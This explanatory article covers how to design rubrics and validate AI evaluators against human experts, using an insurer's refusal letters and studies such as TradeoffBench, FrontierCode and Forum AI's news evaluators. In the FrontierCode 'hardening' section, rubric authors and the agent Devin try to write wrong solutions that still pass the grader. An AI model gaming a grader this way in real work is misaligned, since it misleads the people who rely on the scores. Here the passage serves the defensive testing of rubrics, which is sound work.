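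Pan and colleagues built a test, TradeoffBench, to see what evaluators do when neither of two answers dominates. It pairs answers to simple problems, such as additions and unit conversions, and uses five yes-or-no criteria: whether an answer is correct, complete, properly formatted and short, and whether it includes a required word. In the main test, the evaluators received the true result for each criterion instead of the answers themselves. The instructions told them to pick a winner only if one answer dominated, and explicitly ruled out weights and majority votes.

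Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs in which one answer dominated or the two were equal. On the 1,345 conflicts, they picked a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. But in the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, it always chose the one that passed more criteria, in effect using the majority vote that the instruction ruled out.

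Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. In a similar test, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. However, reasoning can't recover a trade-off that nobody has stated. The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, read the answers itself. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner in 400 judgments of conflicting pairs. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it picked a winner in 176 judgments, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption behind its choice. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which may explain some of the difference.

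An evaluator that merely counts the criteria favoring each response can still agree with people most of the time. HUMAINE is a collection of comparisons in which people judged two AI responses on four criteria and then chose an overall winner. When one response dominated on a person's own scores, the overall choice contradicted those scores less than 1% of the time. Pan and colleagues also tried rules that settle some conflicts. Their figures imply that in 2,725 conflicts where more criteria favored one response than the other, the person's overall choice went with the majority about 89% of the time. Counting would give the wrong answer in the remaining conflicts, about one in nine, where the person cared more about something else.

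A good rule doesn't help if the evaluator and the editor disagree about how responses score on each criterion. Pan and colleagues showed this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They applied the dominance rule to 2,707 comparisons. The result contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when they used that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when they used the average of the other three people's scores. So when an evaluator reaches the wrong verdict, the analyst should check its answers on each criterion before changing the weights.

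### Weighted sums, blockers and strict priority

The simplest rule for the insurer is to add up points. Suppose its five criteria about voice are worth one point each. The sixth criterion, that a letter must not blame the customer, matters more to the editors, so the analyst makes it worth four. The letter that told a customer "you ignored it" and "We won't pay" passes the first five and fails the sixth. Now compare it with this one:

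> Dear Customer, We are sorry to tell you that, after a thorough review by our specialist team, we have declined your claim under exclusion 7(b). You may appeal within eight weeks.

This stiff letter blames nobody but fails every other criterion, so it scores four points. The rude letter scores five, although every editor would reject it and, if forced to choose, would send the stiff one.

Raising the sixth criterion to six points puts the stiff letter ahead, six to five. But if the analyst later adds two one-point criteria that only the rude letter meets, the rude letter leads again, seven to six. The effect of a weight therefore depends on everything else in the rubric. Changing the weight also doesn't help if the pass mark is five points. The rude letter passes whether the sixth criterion is worth four points or six, because it earns five points from the other criteria.

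A blocker avoids both problems. If blaming the customer is a blocker, the company rejects the rude letter however well it scores on other criteria, and the analyst can add criteria without weakening the rule. The stiff letter doesn't blame the customer, but it scores nothing for voice, so it goes back to the writer too.

Strict priority is another way to protect an important criterion. The most important criterion decides, and the next one matters only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order. With six yes-or-no criteria, this is equivalent to weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined.

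| Rule | Rude letter | Stiff letter | Better letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, with "no blame" worth 4 | 5 | 4 | Rude |
| Points, with "no blame" worth 6 | 5 | 6 | Stiff |
| "No blame" as a blocker, 5 points for voice | Rejected | 0 | Stiff, though it needs rewriting |
| Strict priority, with "no blame" first | Fails the first criterion | Passes the first criterion | Stiff |

Strict priority rarely suits a whole list of norms. Suppose naming useful evidence came second and two letters tied on the first criterion. A letter that named useful evidence but failed the four remaining criteria would beat one that passed those four but didn't name any. Editors rarely judge matters of style this way. Strict priority also only ranks letters, so the company would still need a blocker or a pass mark to decide whether the better letter is good enough to send.

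Blockers can also reject good letters, because a single false alarm is enough to fail one. Suppose the rubric has five blockers, and the evaluator wrongly fails 5% of good letters on each. If these errors are independent, the company will reject about 23% of its good letters. A criterion should therefore be a blocker only if the evaluator can judge it reliably. If a criterion is important but hard to judge, the evaluator can send the letters that fail it to a person.

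Blockers can also contradict one another. One might require the letter to give the reason for the refusal, while another forbids medical details in a letter that someone other than the patient will read. If the reason is medical, no such letter can pass both. The editors have to decide which rule takes priority and write the exception into the rubric.

Alternatively, the evaluator can review its answers to the criteria, reread the letter and give an overall verdict. This is probably closest to what editors do. It can also take account of how the criteria interact. For instance, naming useful evidence matters little if the letter gives the wrong reason for the refusal. But nobody can inspect how the model weighs the criteria against each other. An overall verdict may also lead to a different choice from counting the criteria one by one, as Clifford and colleagues found. If the company uses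 an overall judgment, it should require the evaluator to name the criterion it put first and explain why, so that an editor can object.

If the company knows that a criterion matters more than others but not how much more, it can set a range for each weight and let the evaluator decide only when every allowed weighting gives the same result. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE. When each of the four criteria could count for between 20% and 40%, three criteria always outweighed one. This settled 756 comparisons that dominance had left open, but contradicted people's overall choices in 3.9% of them. In another version, safety could count for up to 55%, so the rule withheld a verdict whenever safety alone opposed the other three. This version decided slightly fewer comparisons and made 14 fewer errors.

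The insurer could sensibly apply the blockers first, then add up points for the remaining letters. Letters close to the pass mark can go to an editor, or to an evaluator that must explain its choice.

### Finding weights by asking people to choose

Few editors can say whether avoiding jargon is worth two points or three, but most can choose between two imperfect letters. Policy capturing estimates the weight of each criterion from editors' ratings of whole letters. It can be quicker to write pairs of letters, each better in a different respect, and ask the editor which one they would rather send.

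Suppose E is the weight for naming useful evidence, S the weight for mentioning something specific to the case, and J the weight for avoiding jargon. The letters being compared differ only on these three criteria.

| Letter 1 passes | Letter 2 passes | Editor's choice | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Specific explanation | Letter 1 | E > S |
| Specific explanation | No jargon | Letter 1 | S > J |
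| Evidence | Specific explanation and no jargon | Letter 2 | S + J > E |

Weights of 4, 3 and 2 fit all three answers, and so do weights of 10, 9 and 2. The company can use either set to rank letters, because any weights that satisfy these inequalities will put any two letters in the same order on these three criteria. The exact numbers start to matter when the company sets a pass mark or adds a fourth criterion.

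To find blockers, the analyst keeps improving the letter the editor rejected. If the editor prefers the stiff letter to the rude one, the analyst can add a direct telephone number to the rude letter, then a clear list of next steps. If no improvement changes her mind, blaming the customer is a blocker, and even a large weight would misrepresent her standard. Pan and colleagues likewise point out that vetoes and strict priorities need their own rules, because under weights, enough small advantages can always make up for a large fault.

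Sometimes no set of weights fits an editor's preferences. The editor might prefer evidence to a specific explanation, a specific explanation to plain words, and plain words to evidence. One of these answers may be a mistake, or the letters may have differed in a way the analyst missed. There may also be an exception, such as plain words mattering more in a letter to a bereaved customer.

Pan and colleagues tested this kind of elicitation on 80 of MultiPref's raters. For each rater, they took up to four earlier choices between conflicting responses and worked out which weights would fit. No weights fit the choices of two raters. Out of 4,847 comparisons, the weights settled 110 more than dominance alone. Of those 110, 106 had a clear winner, and the weights contradicted the rater in 16 of them (15%). Using up to eight choices per rater did no better. The researchers used whichever conflicts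 each rater had judged first, so carefully designed pairs might work better. Still, the error rate is high enough that the insurer should test its weights on new letters before relying on them.

### FrontierCode

Software maintainers have had to make these decisions for FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can write code that a project would accept. They wrote rubrics for grading later changes, whereas METR had asked maintainers to review finished ones. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released in June 2026. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and develops its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in how such models rank.

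More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and spent over 40 hours on each. That comes to at least 6,000 hours. The task descriptions are short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark, because the model is supposed to work out what the maintainer wants from the code and the project's guidelines. Each rubric combines several kinds of check:

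| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | It runs tests. For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as function names |
| Does the project still work, and does the code meet its formatting rules? | It runs the project's own commands |
| Are the model's new tests useful? | It runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
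| Does the change leave unrelated code alone? | It checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a language model |
| Is the code readable and consistent with the project's conventions? | A language model reviews it against written instructions |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A criterion is a blocker if failing it would stop a maintainer from merging the change. Blockers can concern speed or scope as well as correctness, while non-blockers usually concern style and readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it passes.

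One task shows why running the code isn't enough. The maintainer of a C++ project wanted every warning to go through a new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the usual channel for reporting problems. For warnings several lines long, the maintainer wanted a single call for the whole message. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the function for only the first line and sent the rest to standard error directly.

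Both versions print identical text, so testing the program's output can't distinguish them. The difference would appear only if someone later changed LOG_WARNING, for example to write warnings to a file. The first line would then go to the file, and the rest would still go to standard error. The task description said to use the new function in every warning but didn't explain how to handle long ones, which an experienced maintainer might have thought too obvious to mention.

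The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so the model's solution scores zero even though it works. If it had been a non-blocker worth a tenth of the points, the same code could have scored 90%. Another maintainer might well have merged the change and tidied up the extra lines afterwards. The choice to make a criterion a blocker or give it a weight is part of the norm, and the insurer should record who made it and why, as it does for the criteria.

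### Hardening the rubric

FrontierCode's authors had to explain the reason for every criterion and then try to break their own rubrics. Lu and colleagues call this process "hardening", and its main steps would work for letters too:

1. The author tries to cheat, by writing a wrong or incomplete solution that still passes. Cognition also has Devin look for ways to do this. If one succeeds, the rubric is too lenient or lacks a criterion.
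2. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.
3. The author writes four different solutions intended to score at different points between 0% and 100%. If their scores come out too close together or in the wrong order, the weights or criteria need work.

The experienced leader of the author's group and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and most tasks go back for revision more than once. Researchers also solve a random sample of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

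The insurer's analyst has already done the first step by writing the rude letter. For the second, an editor might write a letter that offers another visit from an engineer. That letter leaves room for the decision to change, but it fails the criterion about naming evidence that could change the decision, so the criterion needs broader wording. For the third, the editor could write four letters of different quality and have a colleague who hasn't seen their scores rank them. Four letters can be ranked in 24 ways, so a match with the rubric's ranking is unlikely to be chance.

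Involving a colleague helps because an author who writes both the rubric and the test solutions can show only that the two are consistent. Other maintainers of the same project might disagree about which changes to approve. Lu and colleagues state that a change that meets the criteria would be approved, but they report no experiment in which other maintainers judged the same changes without the rubric. They report an 81% improvement in accuracy, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models won't learn them in training.

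### Later versions and scores

In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 allows legitimate use of the internet but gives zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced tasks from 55% more projects, with larger changes and 43% more blockers. It also puts more emphasis on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that a model should infer without being told. If the task description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code, for instance, the model should fix both. The following scores show each model at its best reasoning setting:

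| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

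Cognition's own model dropped from third place to sixth. A month earlier, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had promoted the model using its version 1.1 score, so the new benchmark at least wasn't designed to flatter it. That is some reassurance about bias, but it doesn't show that the rubrics match what maintainers accept.

Extra blockers reduce scores even if the quality of the work stays the same, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models write worse code on the new tasks. If a model has a 90% chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the others, it will clear all of them 48% of the time when there are seven and 35% of the time when there are ten. An average that mixes blockers and weights is also hard to interpret. A score of 45% could mean full marks on 45% of the tasks or three quarters of the marks on 60% of them, with zero on the rest. The first version therefore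 separately reported the share of solutions that cleared every blocker, and the insurer should do the same for its letters.

In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle problems in the merged code, including one security vulnerability. This makes the benchmark more demanding, but the rubrics now describe what maintainers want after many hours of thought, which may be stricter than what they ordinarily accept. The insurer's editors could easily set a similarly strict standard if they spent a week perfecting a rubric. They should mark any criterion that their approved letters often fail, and decide whether it describes the current norm or a new one.

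## Testing the AI evaluator against the people it stands in for

Even after many hours of refinement, a rubric may still be usable only by the people who wrote it, so the insurer should test it with other people before testing the evaluator. Editors who didn't help write the criteria judge the same letters separately, and the analyst measures how often they agree. Once they apply the criteria consistently, the analyst compares the evaluator's verdicts with theirs on letters that weren't used to tune its prompt.

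### From interviews to a tested evaluator

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on evaluators that the company Forum AI built to judge chatbots' answers to questions about the news. The work began with interviews, adapted from cognitive task analysis, in which senior practitioners judged real chatbot answers and explained their reasoning. A small internal group turned the transcripts into "editorial standards", each with a rating scale and a space for reasons, and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently.

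Other experts, most of whom had not worked on the standards, then labeled answers for the gold set. A senior expert settled their disagreements, and if the labelers kept disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrote it. The team then froze the standards and adjusted only the evaluator, because further changes to the standards could have raised agreement by redefining the norm as whatever was easy for the model to judge.

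To rate source quality, the evaluator sorts each source a chatbot cites into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. A formula turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer. To judge neutrality, the evaluator follows a flowchart that begins with the type of question. If the user asked for an argument for one side, a one-sided answer counts as neutral but a refusal doesn't. The evaluator also labels the political lean of answers that fail the neutrality test.

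The team wanted two experts to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67, and the evaluator to reach an F1 above 0.70 against the final labels. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the results on test examples that the team had not used for tuning:

| Standard | Examples | Agreement between experts (alpha, with 95% interval) | Evaluator against final labels (F1) |
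|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 146 | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| State control | 147 | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 159 | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 99 | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

The experts' agreement on political lean narrowly missed the 0.67 threshold. State control and neutrality passed, but their intervals extend well below 0.67, so only the type of source passed clearly. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that their evaluators match the experts' consensus about as well as experts match one another. The table can't establish this, because alpha and F1 are different measures. The evaluator also had an easier task, because it was compared with labels that a senior expert had already cleaned up, while the experts were compared with one another.

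### Expert rubrics and self-written rubrics

The study also tested whether a capable model could build an evaluator without the experts' help. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, received a short description of the task with example questions, answers and citations. Each wrote its own rubric for source quality, ran it and revised it once. The table compares them with the expert-guided evaluator, which also used Claude Code. Spearman's correlation measures how similarly two judges rank the same items, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

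| Measure | Expert-guided | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources (Spearman) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers (Spearman) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on whole answers, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The comparison is uneven because the team repeatedly tuned the expert-guided evaluator against expert labels, while the agents never saw any. The definition of a bad source also came from the experts' categories, so an agent with a sensible but different definition would score badly. The result shows that a model is unlikely to guess a particular panel's standard, which is a good reason to elicit it. But it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that prompt engineering can't replace the experts' reasoning. To test that, the researchers could give one agent only the labels and another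 only the standards, which would show whether the labels or the interviews had made the difference.

Even the expert-guided evaluator ranked whole answers poorly, although it performed well on individual sources. A customer comparing chatbots would probably want the overall ranking. One possible reason for the poor ranking is that an answer's score is the average over its citations, so if most answers have similar averages, small errors can easily change their order.

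Forum AI has a commercial interest in these results. The company charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems, Goldfarb is a co-founder, and some of its experts hold equity, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 chatbot responses as "expert-judged", although the company's technology estimated how experts would have judged them. The benchmark also counts factual errors, but the study reports no validation results for factual accuracy.

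### Matching experts as well as they match one another

A fairer comparison between an evaluator and experts uses the same statistic for both. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on a benchmark of 1,100 law and finance questions, for which 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria. Two experts and three models judged whether answers to 101 of the questions met each criterion. The experts' agreement (kappa) with each other was 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each averaged about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54.

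The two better models were about as close to each expert as the experts were to each other. The experts scored slightly higher on F1 (0.81 against 0.80), which is close enough to call a tie. The evaluator could still make different mistakes from an expert, since it could reach the same average while repeatedly missing one serious fault. The agreement score of 0.59 is also not especially high, falling just short of the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers tells teams to reach before they build an evaluator. In a separate check, independent experts had agreed with 93.9% of PRBench's criteria, so experts can agree that a criterion belongs in the rubric and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

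Many studies instead compare the evaluator with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's scores. A median is less erratic than one person's score, which makes it easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on three sets of software ratings. In one, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. The students' alpha with one another was 0.23, and the model Mistral Large reached 0.28 against their median, so it seemed to do better than people. But when the researchers compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students' alpha rose to 0.40. This was higher than the model's, though with so few pieces of code the difference wasn't statistically significant.

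Models can also seem to do better than people on the most disputed items because of how those items are selected. When three people had all given a code summary different scores for its content, GPT-4-turbo agreed with their median far better than they agreed with each other. But choosing items on which people disagree ensures low agreement between those people. He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the model's place and selected items on which the other two disagreed. That rater gained a similar lead, so the model's lead is no evidence of unusual skill.

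The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all scored below the corrected human figure on every criterion in the three datasets. They also did poorly on some items that people found easy, with an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68 on summaries whose content all three people had scored identically. The insurer should therefore report results separately for letters on which its editors agreed and letters on which they split, since errors on the first group are much harder to excuse.

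### When one statistic looks good

The measured agreement between an AI evaluator and human experts can depend heavily on the choice of statistic. In *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri used Claude Sonnet 4 at Amazon to turn learning designers' feedback on workplace training into scoring rubrics and apply them. They compared the model's scores for 13 pieces of training with 60 expert ratings. One version of the intraclass correlation reached 0.94, which suggests near-perfect consistency. But the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was only 0.31, and Spearman's rank correlation was 0.37.

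The intraclass correlation has several versions. Some describe single ratings and others averages, and some ignore a constant difference between judges. The paper doesn't identify the version behind the 0.94 or the metrics it covers. Averaging alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If single ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

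With r at 0.31 and five ratings, that gives 0.69. The average error of 0.40 on a "normalized scale" isn't reassuring either. If the scale ran from 0 to 1, two people choosing scores at random would differ by only 0.33 on average. Choma and colleagues reasonably present the results as a baseline for further refinement, but a reader who saw only the 0.94 would think the work was finished.

The correlation between an editor's scores and the evaluator's can mislead because it ignores a constant difference in strictness. If the editor gives three letters 1, 2 and 3 points and the evaluator gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, although they never give a letter the same score.

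The F1 figures in the Forum AI table are averages over the possible labels, weighted by how common each label is, so they can be high even if the evaluator fails on a rare label. If one source in ten were state-controlled and the evaluator never flagged any, it would score 0.95 on ordinary sources and 0 on state-controlled ones. The weighted average would be 0.85, well above Forum AI's threshold, while the unweighted average would be 0.47. Forum AI's evaluator scored 0.95 unweighted, so it does catch state-controlled sources.

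The analyst can guard against this by calculating how an evaluator that ignores the work would score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, did this for a set of ratings of AI replies. A rule that ignored the replies gave the same score as the human 60% of the time, while three current language models did so 39% to 55% of the time. For yes-or-no criteria, the analyst can instead use balanced accuracy, as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) does. This measure averages the evaluator's accuracy on work that meets a criterion and its accuracy on work that doesn't, so an evaluator that passes everything scores 50%, however rare the failures are.

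### How large the gold set should be

Suppose the evaluator agrees with the editors on 45 of 50 test letters, or 90%. Another 50 letters might have given a different result. If p is the observed agreement and n the number of letters, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the evaluator agrees with the editors on 45 of 50 letters, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so it could disagree with them on as many as one letter in five or as few as one in twenty-five. With 180 agreements in 200 letters, the interval narrows to 85% to 93%, so four times as many letters roughly halves its width. The formula assumes that the letters are independent, so if fifty letters come from only three templates, the uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests.

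Chrome for Developers recommends 30 to 50 expert labels for building an evaluator and another 15 to 20 for a final test. If the evaluator agrees with the experts on 18 of 20 test items, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate is 70% to 97%. A test this small can expose a very bad evaluator but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

The number of bad letters matters even more than the total. If only five of the 50 letters break the norm and the evaluator catches four, the interval for its recall runs from about 38% to 96%. The analyst should add more bad letters, as Forum AI did with rare types of answer, but also keep a random sample to estimate how common bad letters are in normal work.

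Chrome also suggests having a model draft the labels and experts correct them. This saves time, but it doesn't suit the test letters, which editors should judge before they see a model's labels.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate evaluator can raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose that 5% of the insurer's letters break the norm. The evaluator catches 90% of those, which is its sensitivity (another name for recall), and passes 90% of good letters, which is its specificity. For 1,000 letters:

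| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters that break the norm | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good letters | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad letters, 90% of the same evaluator's alarms would be correct. The company can still use it to choose letters for an editor to read, since 140 letters take much less time to read than 1,000 and include nearly all the bad ones. But if the evaluator rejected letters automatically, about two out of three rejections would be mistakes. Raising specificity to 99% would make about 83% of alarms correct.

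The evaluator also makes the letters look worse than they are, by flagging 14% of them when only 5% are bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats this as a bias that a company can estimate from examples judged by both people and the model. The correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The denominator, Youden's J, is close to zero when the evaluator is barely better than chance, which makes the correction very unstable.

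The evaluator's error rates may differ between writers. Suppose claims handlers and an AI model both write bad letters 5% of the time, but the evaluator wrongly flags 10% of the handlers' good letters and 14% of the model's. It will flag 14% of all the handlers' letters and about 18% of the model's, so the model will seem worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one correction to all the models being compared without justification, and advises people who use AI evaluators to report a confidence interval for each error rate.

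### How evaluators misapply rubrics

An evaluator may reach the right verdict without paying enough attention to the work. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict an evaluator's verdicts on medical answers and research reports using only the text of each criterion. The classifier did better than chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this result doesn't necessarily show bias. For example, a person could guess without reading any letters that more of them will name a clause than will explain exactly what evidence could change the decision.

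The researchers then tested the evaluator more directly, using pairs of medical answers, one written to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The evaluator changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion instead, the verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The evaluator was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, and another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, so some pairs may not have been true opposites. Current models may do much better. The insurer can run the same check by planting a defect, such as a second apology, in a letter that passes.

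AI evaluators can also apply the same criterion differently when its wording or position changes. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tried to prevent this with RULERS, a method in which a model turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The evaluator applies it to every text and cites evidence for its answers. A final step uses up to 200 examples scored by people to adjust the evaluator's scores to the human scale. With GPT-4o mini as the evaluator, agreement with human scores on student essays was 0.71, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more. Simply asking the model for a score gave 0.46, or 0.54 with a similar adjustment. Agreement also stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. On summaries, however, simpler methods did better with two of the four models.

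A high average score may only mean that the test was easy. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted criterion-level judgments into easy cases, on which four models agreed, and hard cases, on which they didn't. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the easy cases and 56% on the hard ones, barely above chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 85% on the hard cases, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept a hard case only if o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on its label. People who checked a sample of labels from the easy and hard cases agreed with 85% of them, so some of the evaluators' apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

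Asking a second model is a weak check on any of these failures, because both models may make the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. On every dataset with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with people. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the models had erred independently. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors.

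### Tracing a mismatch

When the evaluator and the gold set disagree, the label, the rubric or the model may be wrong. Suppose a letter includes the sentence, "The seal had perished, as it does when nobody checks it." The evaluator marks this as not blaming the customer, but the editor labeled it as blaming the customer. The analyst gives the letter, the claim file and the rubric to two writers who haven't seen either verdict, and asks them to apply the rubric exactly as written. The editor also judges the letter again without seeing her old label.

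| Writers applying the rubric | Editor on rereading | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the evaluator | Changes her verdict | Label | Correct it and note the reason |
| Agree with the evaluator | Keeps her verdict | Rubric | Ask what the rubric leaves out |
| Agree with the editor's label | Keeps her verdict | Model, prompt or missing material | Test the evaluator on altered versions of the letter |
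| Disagree with each other | Either | Ambiguous criterion | Reword it and test it on new letters |

Here the writers agree with the evaluator, because the letter never mentions the customer. The editor keeps her verdict and asks, "Who else would have checked it?" The rubric needs an example of implied blame.

The analyst should also have the editor reread some letters on which the evaluator and the label agreed. If she rereads only the mismatches, every label she changes will raise the evaluator's score, and mistakes she shares with the evaluator will stay hidden.

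If the evaluator is consistently stricter than the editors across many letters, the rubric may omit a convention about how harshly to score. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models scored lower on average than people on six of seven datasets with graded scales, and suggested unstated conventions as a possible cause. The models had also read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the people had followed the original instructions, so the insurer should check that its editors and its evaluator are working from the same text.

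If the model seems to be at fault, the analyst should first confirm that it received the claim file and that the passages it cites exist. Running the same letter several times will show whether the verdict is stable. A simple prompt is worth trying before a complicated one. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of prompting models to score essays, biology tasks and responses to harmful requests. A single prompt containing the whole rubric gave the largest and most consistent improvement over basic evaluators. More elaborate methods often did worse, and automatic prompt optimization sometimes overfitted to the artificial examples used for tuning. The study used older models and measured only overall scores, so separate questions may still be better for locating a fault.

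The evaluator needs another test after every repair. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the same model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators, because changing the rubric changes what the scores measure. If the insurer changes a criterion, its editors must relabel the affected letters under the new wording. Chrome for Developers also advises realigning the evaluator whenever the underlying model changes. Each new test needs letters that the analyst hasn't used before.

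## What is lost when a norm is written down

An evaluator can agree with the gold set on nearly every letter and still apply a poorer standard than the editors do. If the editors followed the rubric when they labeled the letters, whatever the rubric omits is missing from their labels too. Finding the omission requires comparing rubric scores with the choices that similar experts make without a rubric. In one recent comparison, lawyers who picked the better of two answers did far better than lawyers who scored answers with a rubric. But much older research found that simple explicit rules often predict better than the experts they are modeled on. Whether the insurer should expect to lose or gain by writing its norm down depends on why these results differ.

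### Lawyers with and without a rubric

The lawyers' choices come from the benchmark *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. One task is to revise a clause in a client's favor, and another is to prepare questions for potential jurors. Lawyers had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other lawyers had reviewed it. Most criteria add points for content, structure or style, and some subtract points for faults such as invented facts.

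To compare the two methods, the researchers needed answers whose order of quality they knew in advance:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels. Its instructions asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.
2. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level, without knowing which was which. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience.
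3. On alternate tasks, the lawyer either scored all three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs and chose the better one each time. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.
4. The researchers checked how well the scores and the choices reproduced the intended order.

The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Choosing the better answer | Scoring with the rubric |
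|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs that a lawyer put in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap looks very large in the first row and modest in the second because only the first row pools the judgments of all the lawyers who worked on a task. The researchers pooled choices with the Bradley-Terry model and averaged the rubric scores. Lawyers made about 17 choices for each pair of levels in a task. If each choice is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling improved the rubric results much less. The average scores put a given pair of levels in the right order in only 53% to 60% of tasks, close to the 50% expected by chance. If a rubric's criteria don't track a quality, having more people apply the rubric can't make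 up for that.

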